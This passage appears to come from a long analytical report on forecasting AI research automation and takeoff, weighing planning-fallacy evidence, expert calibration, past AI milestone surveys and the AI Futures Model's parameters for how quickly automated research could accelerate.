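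Meadows and Marquis also checked estimates of the chance that a project would succeed technically. These estimates differed little between the projects that succeeded and those that failed, so experts' separate estimates of the probability that the researchers would never build an SAR may also be unreliable. However, the sample was small, and the staff were judging ordinary commercial products.

Software projects overrun by less. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* reports average cost overruns of 30% to 40% in most surveys. The much-quoted figure of 89%, from the consultancy Standish Group, is an outlier. McKinsey's *R&D that's on time and on budget?* reports average schedule overruns of about 25% across more than 1,100 software projects and about 30% across 1,600 chip designs, more than 80% of which were late.

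### Ranges that are too narrow

Multiplying an expert's estimates by a fixed factor can correct a consistent bias, but it doesn't fix a range that is too narrow. Jørgensen, the software engineering researcher, reports that when software professionals are 90% confident that a project's effort will fall within a range, the actual effort falls within it only about 60% to 70% of the time.

If the same were true of human-only times, the interval of 1.5 to 10 years from SC to SAR would be much too narrow. If a lognormal range meant to contain 90% of outcomes contains only 65%, the true spread, σ, is about 1.8 times the stated one. Widening the distribution by that factor gives an 80% interval of about 0.7 to 21 years. In software, however, many misses are projects that took more effort than the top of the range, so a better correction might raise the top by a larger factor than it lowers the bottom.

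Experts may not adjust the width of a range to the probability attached to it. In an experiment reported in a 2004 paper, Jørgensen, Karl Halvor Teigen and Kjetil Moløkken asked different groups for ranges that they were 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% sure of, and the ranges were about equally wide. If AI researchers respond in the same way, their "80% interval" is a range that feels reasonable, and the 80% is a poor guide to how likely the range is to contain the true duration.

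### Tasks with and without AI

METR's trial in early 2025 tested whether people can judge how much AI changes the time a task takes. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine learning researchers predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The programmers actually took 19% longer with AI.

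After finishing the tasks, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually added 19%. This matters for human-only estimates because an expert who now works with AI has to imagine working without it. If a task takes her ten hours with AI and she thinks AI saves 20%, she will estimate 12.5 hours without it. If AI actually adds 19%, the task would take her 8.4 hours without it, so her estimate is almost 50% too long.

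AI has improved greatly since early 2025, so someone who has learned that people overrate its help may now underestimate it. The trial is better evidence that people misjudge AI's effect than that they always exaggerate it. Its tasks also took about two hours on average, and a programmer might notice a difference more easily in tasks of that length than in a research program lasting years.

Even the time a task takes people without AI is often an estimate. In the study that introduced time horizons, METR timed people on 148 of its 169 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for the other 21. The January 2026 version of the task set has 31 tasks longer than eight hours, up from 14, and most of the 31 have only estimated times. Timing people is expensive, especially on the longest tasks.

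How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems in its code. That gap is larger than most recorded overruns. An expert who pictures newcomers working towards an SAR could therefore give a much longer estimate than one who pictures the people who built the SC, even if both judge the difficulty correctly.

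### AI milestones that arrived early

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay by the writer Scott Alexander, compared the median predictions with what had happened. Alexander found that six were too early and six too late. The researchers had predicted that AI would be able to write a high school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it could.

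The repeat survey in 2022 was much less accurate. Nine of the milestones arrived before the median date and none after it. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. AI had passed at least three before the survey began, including poker, which the researchers expected in 2027. According to Alexander, ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years.

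The grades are partly subjective. Alexander's tables are inconsistent about whether AI had already reached two milestones: transcribing speech as well as a person does and reconstructing a scene from video. Excluding both leaves four 2016 predictions that were too late, instead of six.

His comparison also came too soon to judge the most distant predictions. The 2016 panel expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, in 2051. In November 2025, the company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human score was 90. The panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and AI had done so by 2026. The 2022 panel predicted 2027 and 2037 for these milestones, which was still too late.

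Physical skills took longer than expected. The 2016 panel expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but none could in 2023. In the 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. These researchers were poor at judging which skills would be hard for AI, which a forecaster has to do when dividing the gap from SC to SAR into cases.

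Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard but possible problem, whatever the current date. If so, the predicted date should get a year later each year. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone became three years later, half the six years expected if nothing else changed. The estimate of four years from SC to SAR may have been chosen partly in this way.

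People with good forecasting records also expected progress to be slower than it was. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

Forecasts of energy technology have also lagged behind actual progress. In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared 2019 costs for six technologies with predictions from experts and simple statistical models. Almost all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, and the experts did worse than the models. Meng and colleagues thought the likely cause was structural change in the energy sector, driven by government policy, markets and social forces.

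### Which pattern applies to human-only estimates

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman appeals to Hofstadter's law. An *AI 2027* writer conceded that this is reasonable insofar as the forecast resembles planning. Another commenter objected that applying Newman's arguments in 2020 would have meant rejecting the progress that AI went on to make by 2025.

The findings from the milestone surveys and the project records can both be right, because they measure different things. A surveyed expert who correctly judged the amount of work but failed to foresee the growth in chips and staff would have predicted too late a date. The human-only question excludes that growth, which removes this source of error.

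Growth in research effort could explain the error in the Putnam prediction. The 2016 panel expected the milestone to take 35 years, and it took nine. If 35 years was right for research at the 2016 pace, steady growth in effort of about 29% a year would fit that work into nine years. For the prediction about theorems, fitting 50 years of work into ten would require growth of about 30% a year.

Training computation and spending on AI both grew much faster than that, although research effort doesn't increase in proportion to computing power. Given the survey results, researchers may therefore have judged the difficulty of the work correctly, or even underestimated it. We can't tell from the same calculation whether they did, because nobody knows how much growth they expected. If they already expected 30% a year, they overestimated the work.

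AI milestones have arrived earlier than surveys predicted, but this is weak evidence that estimates of human-only research time are too long. A forecaster who shortened those estimates in response would risk counting growth in chips and staff, which the question excludes.

Project overruns are more relevant evidence, but Kokotajlo and Lifland were imagining the work of a fictional company's staff, not planning their own project. In the last of Buehler and colleagues' experiments, observers overestimated how long other students would take to finish an assignment. The observers also made more use of the students' past experience than the students did.

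Kokotajlo and Lifland's method has features of both positions. They had no plan to defend, but they reached their estimate by imagining routes to an SAR, much as the students thought through how their work would go right. However, one of their cases was a scientific obstacle, whereas few of the students' thoughts were about anything going wrong. Their estimate is therefore likely to be biased towards short times, but probably less than the students' estimates were.

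In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that its scenario, *AI 2027*, had made for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, everything takes about 1.5 times as long as predicted, the same ratio as for the weapon systems. The forecast was of calendar time over less than a year, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how long people would take to build an SAR. The later speedup at AI companies also makes the figure a poor guide to 2027.

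### A forecast that nobody can score

Forecasters will at most see how long the step takes with AI. They can use that to test the human-only time and the progress multiplier only in combination, so waiting won't settle the direction of the bias.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that the work from SC to SAR would take four years without AI and that the multiplier will rise from 5 to 25. The predicted calendar time is then 0.4 years. If the step takes 0.8 years, the work may have been twice as large as she thought, or AI may have been half as helpful. Even if the step takes exactly 0.4 years, she may have been wrong about both, because eight years of work with a multiplier rising from 10 to 50 would also take 0.4 years.

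An estimate for even a single problem can become impossible to check once AI has solved it. Epoch AI publishes a set of open mathematics problems and asks the mathematician who contributed each one for a rough guess of how long an expert would need to solve it. For a problem about hypergraphs, a generalization of networks, the guess was one to three months. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem in March 2026. Mathematicians can't attempt it anymore without the risk of having seen the answer, so nobody will learn whether the guess was right. The guesses can still be compared with the order in which AI solves the problems, but that order measures difficulty for AI, not how long a human expert would need.

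Forecasters can also dispute what their forecast meant. Marshall and Meckling complained that estimators excused their errors by saying they had costed a different design from the one the contractor built. Similarly, a forecaster whose SAR arrives later than she predicted could say that an earlier system already met the definition, or that the company's SC was weaker than the one she had in mind.

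A single outcome is very little evidence about whether an expert's range was well calibrated. A well-calibrated expert's 80% intervals should miss one time in five. If the actual time from SC to SAR falls outside her interval, she may have been overconfident or unlucky, and only a longer record of her estimates could show which.

### Correcting with a reference class

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is to ignore the plan and look at how similar projects went. In the method that the Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes, the planner collects a sample of similar projects, works out the distribution of the quantity she wants to estimate, and places her own project within that distribution. In a simpler version, she adjusts her estimate by the ratio of actual to predicted values in the sample.

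The table applies the simpler version to the estimate of four years from SC to SAR.

| Reference class | Actual time divided by predicted time | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects (McKinsey) | 1.25 | 5 years |
| Chip designs (McKinsey) | 1.3 | 5.2 years |
| Ten weapon systems (Marshall and Meckling) | 1.5 | 6 years |
| Student theses (Buehler and colleagues) | 1.6 | 6.5 years |
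| Twelve weapons programs, if extra cost had become extra time | 3.2 | 13 years |

The first four corrections are small compared with the published interval of 1.5 to 10 years, but the last raises the estimate above 10 years. The choice between them depends mostly on how the reference projects handled unexpected work. If managers limited delays by spending more, the time ratios are too low for a staff that can't grow. In that case, the right ratio for a military-style project is between 1.5 and 3.2, since some of the extra money went to things other than work.

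A correction to the first gap also lengthens the later ones. Raising the estimate of the first gap from four years to six would raise *X*, the time from an automated median researcher to an SAR, from about five years to seven. Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula then gives 32 years from SAR to SIAR instead of 19. Together, these changes add 15 years of human-only work, but only about five months of calendar time if Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers are right.

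The method's weak point is the choice of reference class. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends the method for projects that are broadly similar to earlier ones, and nothing on record closely resembles turning a superhuman coder (SC) into a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Unlike a schedule, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median already accounts for cases in which the research goes badly, so multiplying it by a full overrun ratio would count some of the same problems twice. A forecaster might reasonably move the median to five or six years and put more probability above ten years.

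### Better questions and practice

Reminding experts of past delays isn't enough to make their estimates accurate. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 students to predict when they would finish a short computer assignment. One group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. Another group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

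| Group | Predicted | Actual | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% |
| Connected past work to this assignment | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% |

Only the last group's predictions were free of bias. To adapt the procedure for estimating how long humans alone would take, an interviewer could ask each expert how far her last few research projects overran, how long this work would take if it overran as much, and what would plausibly cause such an overrun.

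The procedure made the predictions longer but no more precise. The average size of the error was 1.9 days in the last group and 1.8 days in the group with no reminder, because the last group made fewer predictions that were too short but more that were too long. The procedure could therefore improve the median of a panel's estimates of human-only time without making any one expert more reliable.

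Asking a different question can help when experts give ranges that are too narrow. In a 2004 study of projects at two software companies, Jørgensen compared the usual request for a minimum and maximum effort with asking how likely the effort was to exceed a given amount. The second approach produced much more realistic estimates of uncertainty. For an SAR, an interviewer could ask the expert how likely the work is to take more than twice their median estimate. This question would probably lengthen the right tail, because it resembles the fixed-years format, which gave later dates in the AI surveys.

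Practice with feedback has a poor record of improving estimates in software. Tanja Gruschke and Jørgensen reported in 2008 on programmers who repeatedly estimated a task, did it and learned how far off they had been. Most began overconfident and stayed that way. Those who improved tended to use an explicit method, such as checking how large their earlier errors had been, instead of relying on intuition.

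Forecasting websites also give people practice, because they score every prediction, and they can give more weight to people who have done well. Alexander cites Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on one such site, Metaculus, of which 56 were about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule in both groups, but the advantage on AI questions was only about 70% as large. Most such questions are settled within months, so a good score is limited evidence of skill at estimating research that takes years.

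### Testing experts on past milestones

The closest substitute for scoring a human-only estimate is to give experts test questions, as in Cooke's method, about research that people finished before AI could help much. A tester would describe a subfield as it stood in, say, 2012, name a later result, and ask how long researchers took to reach it, with the answer given as a median and an 80% interval.

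Even experts who don't remember the dates will know that a problem was solved and which idea worked. Using obscure results from neighboring fields would reduce this advantage. The tester should also include problems from the same period that remain open, and allow "still unsolved" as an answer, because a test of only solved problems would reward people who expect research to go well.

Staff and computing power grew throughout the period, so anyone testing the estimates has to choose between scoring them against calendar time and against years of work at a fixed pace. Calendar time is easy to check but includes the effect of that growth. A human-only forecast needs years of work at a fixed pace, but calculating them requires a guess about how much the growth contributed. If effort grew by 30% a year, a result that took five calendar years took about ten years of work at the starting pace.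 If effort grew by 15% a year, the same result took about seven years of work.

The test would also need many questions. On average, an expert whose 80% intervals contain 80% of the answers will miss four out of 20, while one whose intervals contain only 65% will miss seven. But the first expert has about a 9% chance of missing seven or more through bad luck, so a 20-question test can detect severe overconfidence but will often fail to detect the moderate kind that Jørgensen found.

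## Estimating the inputs to research instead of its duration

Few researchers could say how long their company would need to build an SAR without AI, but most have some idea of how much better their best colleague is than their median one at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Model, which replaced the takeoff forecast in December 2025, takes quantities like the latter as inputs and simulates how they combine to produce the time between milestones, so forecasters don't have to estimate that time directly.

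### How the model works

The model divides AI research into coding, which covers everything involved in carrying out an experiment, and research taste. It then repeats the same loop over many small steps of time:

1. Coding labor and chips together determine how many experiments a company can run.
2. The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives research effort. A company with twice the taste learns as much from 50 experiments as another learns from 100.
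3. Effort accumulates into research stock.
4. A larger stock makes software more efficient, so the same chips can train a more capable AI.
5. The more capable AI codes better and has better taste, which raises research effort.

The first milestone is now the automated coder (AC), an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AC is easier to reach than an SC, which also has to beat a workforce thirty times as large and as fast. The company also keeps buying chips throughout, whereas the human-only method held the number of chips fixed.

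Chips limit how much an AC can do. In his AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that even infinite coding labor would make research only about 15 times as fast in the model, because the company would still have to wait for experiments. Better taste gets around this limit by making each experiment more valuable. The informal essay *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes a hypothetical extreme, a researcher with such good taste that she can work out the next design from past experiments.

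### When progress speeds up

Two parameters decide whether improvements in taste alone can make progress accelerate:

- *m*: each tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^*m*, through better taste.
- β (beta): each tenfold gain in software efficiency requires the research stock to grow by a factor of 10^β.

With Lifland's median parameters from December 2025 (*m* = 0.248 and β = 0.315), a tenfold gain in efficiency requires about 2.07 times the stock and makes research about 1.77 times as fast. The next tenfold gain requires 2.07 times as much effort, so it takes 17% longer than the previous one even at the higher speed. If *m* were larger than β, each tenfold gain would take less time than the one before.

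In the new model, with only taste improving, each doubling of the progress multiplier takes 2^(β/*m* − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the previous one. Under the old forecast's medians, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one.

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 19 months. If the ratio is 1.2 instead, they take 13 years.

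Lifland's parameter ranges allow both outcomes. Doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as under the old medians.

Takeoff doesn't have to be slow even if each doubling takes longer than the last, because the company is also adding chips and automating more of its coding. With Lifland's parameters, the median simulation went from AC to ASI in about five years. The new model gives less probability than the old one to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. The old model had no new chips to speed research up again once it stalled.

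The new parameters also imply a human-only time. Lifland now assumed that the best researcher's taste was 3.7 times the median researcher's, so a SIAR's would be 3.7², or 13.7, times the best researcher's. Improving taste that much requires the stock to grow by a factor of 13.7^(β/*m*), or about 28. Starting from the 15 years of stock that the old forecast assumed at the SAR, a fixed staff with fixed chips would need about 400 years to reach a SIAR, compared with the published median of 19. Most of the increase comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

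### Where the numbers come from

The value of *m* combines two estimates. One is the gap in research taste between the median and best researchers, which comes mostly from surveys. The model treats the best researcher as one in a thousand, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median. If the best researcher's taste is 3.7 times as good as the median researcher's, each standard deviation makes taste about 1.5 times as good. A survey of 12 people gave some support for using the same factor throughout the human range.

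The other estimate is how quickly AI moves through that range. Lifland and his colleagues looked at how fast AI went from ordinary to outstanding human performance in other domains, and assumed that research taste would improve at a similar rate. With an *m* of 0.248, a tenfold gain in efficiency moves an AI up about 1.35 standard deviations, so it needs a little over two such gains to get from the level of the median researcher to that of the best.

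They estimate β by starting the simulation in the early or mid-2010s and choosing the value that best reproduces the progress that followed. If the research stock doubled while software became ten times as efficient, for example, β would be about 0.3. This is a better basis than the old method's guess, but nobody recorded the research stock, so the model has to reconstruct it from estimates of past staff and chips and an assumption about how the two combine.

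The evidence for *m* is weaker. People can measure AI's progress through the range of human ability only where they can score performance, and research taste is hard to score. Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody had studied, at least publicly, how quickly AI's taste improves as its general ability grows.

Baig, Joren and Benton have tried to measure research taste with a benchmark called TASTE, in which a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. They estimate that experienced researchers would get 77% right. Leading models scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. With only 92 pairs, even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

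By contrast, the AI Futures Project reports that preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste, on tasks with verifiable answers. Models may be much better at predicting checkable results than at judging which proposal is worth pursuing. Using one evaluation rather than the other to set a takeoff model's starting point would produce a very different forecast.

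Surveys of human researchers can't show how research taste grows above the human range. By the model's definition, a SIAR is about 9.3 standard deviations above the median researcher. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* imagines a field of two million people. Someone six standard deviations above the median would be the best researcher in 500 such fields combined, and human variation probably ends at seven to nine standard deviations. The model keeps multiplying taste by nearly the same factor for each further standard deviation, and slows the growth only as taste approaches an assumed limit.

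Other inputs are also largely matters of judgement, including how much taste an AC will have when it arrives. The 90% interval for the speedup from infinite coding labor is 2 to 201 times, which as a ratio is hardly narrower than the old interval for SAR to SIAR.

### How the parameters changed in 2026

AI Futures Project's first quarterly update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, mainly concerned the time to an AC. At that point the model estimated when an AC would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon to a chosen length. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median estimate for the AC's arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from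 early 2032 to mid-2030.

The required horizon had always been a weak point. Lifland originally put it at more than a century, about forty times Kokotajlo's figure for the same system. In August, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the AC will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

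Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that an AC would make them 20 times as fast, and that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. This simple calculation gives an AC in spring 2028. In the full model, the doublings get faster as AI speeds up research.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the methods aren't fully independent. The same people chose the parameters for all three, and Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift parameters.

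The August update also raised some of the estimates that determine *m*, partly because of P-Zero's work. The table shows each forecaster's median estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves (the slope) and of the gap between the best and median researchers. The last two columns are calculated from these estimates, assuming that β stays at 0.315 and that *m* is proportional to the slope and to the logarithm of the gap, as the model's formula implies.

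| Forecaster | Taste slope | Best-to-median gap | Implied *m* | Time for each doubling, relative to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

The forecasters' estimates differ by much less than their uncertainty, but by enough to change whether they imply slowing down or speeding up. With the same 15 years of stock, Kokotajlo's values would also cut the implied human-only time between SAR and SIAR from about 400 years to 140.

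Two corrections in August made the model forecast slower progress. A company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, so the model now simulates the training run, which rules out some of the fastest takeoffs. The other correction fixed the model's calibration, which had treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would manage without AI. Once AI began to help noticeably, that error made the model predict milestones too early.

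In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged events to be moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo's forecast had been the earliest, with a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

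A human-only estimate could not have changed in this way, because a measured speedup is not evidence of how long people would take by themselves. The new method can use such a measurement directly. But if a forecast moves by a year or more in three months, either it was badly wrong before or it is too sensitive now.

### Estimates from efficiency trends

Other researchers have tried to infer the return on research from how quickly software has improved, without separating out research taste. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, has three main inputs: the initial speedup from fully automating AI research, the return on research effort (*r*), and how much software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits. As in the takeoff forecast, an *r* above 1 makes progress accelerate, but in this model progress slows again as software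 approaches those limits.

A companion analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimates the return, *r*, by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. If efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, each doubling of research effort brings two doublings of efficiency, so *r* is 2. On its estimates, software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1.

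The weakness is that researchers also had more chips each year. Suppose that chips for experiments doubled every year too, and that labor and chips contribute equally to research. The combined input then grew by three quarters of a doubling for each doubling of efficiency. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency doubles the labor but not the chips. The combined input then grows by only half a doubling, less than the three quarters needed to keep progress steady, so progress slows down. The same trends can therefore imply that progress will speed up or slow down, depending on how much chips contribute. Better records of researchers and chips would help, but they wouldn't show how well labor can replace chips when AI labor becomes nearly free.

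Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest version of the feedback, in which research effort equals software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips. Software that is ten times as efficient lets the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers, who do ten times as much research. In the AI Futures Model's terms, *m* is 1. If *m* were 1 and β were still 0.315, each doubling would take 0.62 times as long as the last, a faster acceleration than in the old forecast. The comparison is rough because the two models measure effort differently, but it shows how much the result depends on whether extra copies of an AI researcher are useful without extra chips.

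### Treating past research as failed attempts

In an earlier report, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2021, Davidson used a method that needs no theory of how research works. He treated past work on AI as a series of trials, each of which might have produced human-level AI but didn't. A trial could be a calendar year, a quantity of computation or a quantity of research, such as a researcher-year. Each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed.

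If the first trial had a chance *p* of success and *n* trials have failed, the chance for the next one is:

- 1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

Suppose a forecaster gives the first researcher-year a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, and the field has put in 10,000 researcher-years without success. The next researcher-year then has a 1 in 30,000 chance. A staff of 1,700 would add 17,000 researcher-years in a decade, which gives a 36% chance of success in that time. The median wait would be about 18 years, or 29 years if the first researcher-year had only a 1 in 40,000 chance.

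Davidson counted from 1956, when the field got its name, and gave a central estimate of an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. The method was meant as a starting point for someone who knows how long people have tried but little else. It doesn't account for how close they have come, so the forecast is the same whether they have solved nine tenths of the problem or none of it.

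The method is a poor way to estimate the time from SC to SAR because nobody has yet tried to build an SAR starting from an SC, so *n* is zero and the estimate depends entirely on the guess for *p*. Counting all past AI research as failed attempts would make *n* larger, but most of that work had no realistic chance of producing an SAR. The method is still a useful check on the right tail. With a fixed staff, it gives a power-law distribution of waiting times with an infinite mean, because a long run of failures is evidence that the problem is hard. An expert who is confident of success within ten years should be able to say what she knows that rules out such a run.

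### Better questions, more assumptions

The strength of the AI Futures Model is that people can answer many of its questions from experience, and experiments can improve some of the answers. A company could give its median and best researchers the same set of past experiments and test whose predictions were more accurate. It could ration chips for a few teams and measure how much they slowed down. No experiment of that size can test a guess that a milestone would take human researchers alone four years.

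The model still requires forecasters to imagine research without AI. An AC must do as much alone as human coders would do without AI, and the forecasters needed the August correction because they had to estimate how fast progress would be without AI's help. Anyone who finds unaided research hard to picture will have the same difficulty here, but they only have to picture it at today's level of technology, not after someone has built an SC.

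The model also adds assumptions about how its inputs fit together. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out research taste. It assumes that people do only the tasks AI can't, so when AI can do 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labor. METR's model took about 15 hours to build and write up, and its date is close to Lifland's median for the AC at the time. This agreement gives some support to the date of automation, but not to the speed of takeoff, which depends on what happens after people have no tasks left.

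Inputs can also affect results in ways that are hard to see. When one user of the AI Futures Model changed how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, the time from AC to ASI rose from 2.7 years to more than four. The parameter describes coding progress before the AC, so it isn't obvious why it would affect what comes afterwards. The takeoff probably slowed because a later AC arrives when the supply of chips is growing more slowly. With the human-only method, a forecaster could change the SC's arrival date without changing the takeoff.

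The forecasters don't take the model's output as their own forecast. In December 2025, the model gave a 43% chance of getting from AC to ASI within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because the model left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less for predicting takeoff than for predicting when an AC would arrive.

The new method is clearly better for the period before an AC, because forecasters can compare its inputs with measurements every few months. Its advantage is much smaller after an SAR, because *m* then describes machines that nobody has studied. A forecaster could check the two methods against each other by showing an expert the human-only time that her inputs imply. If she accepts Lifland's original values for *m* and β but thinks people could get from an SAR to a SIAR in 19 years, she has to revise at least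 one of these estimates or the 15 years of research stock.
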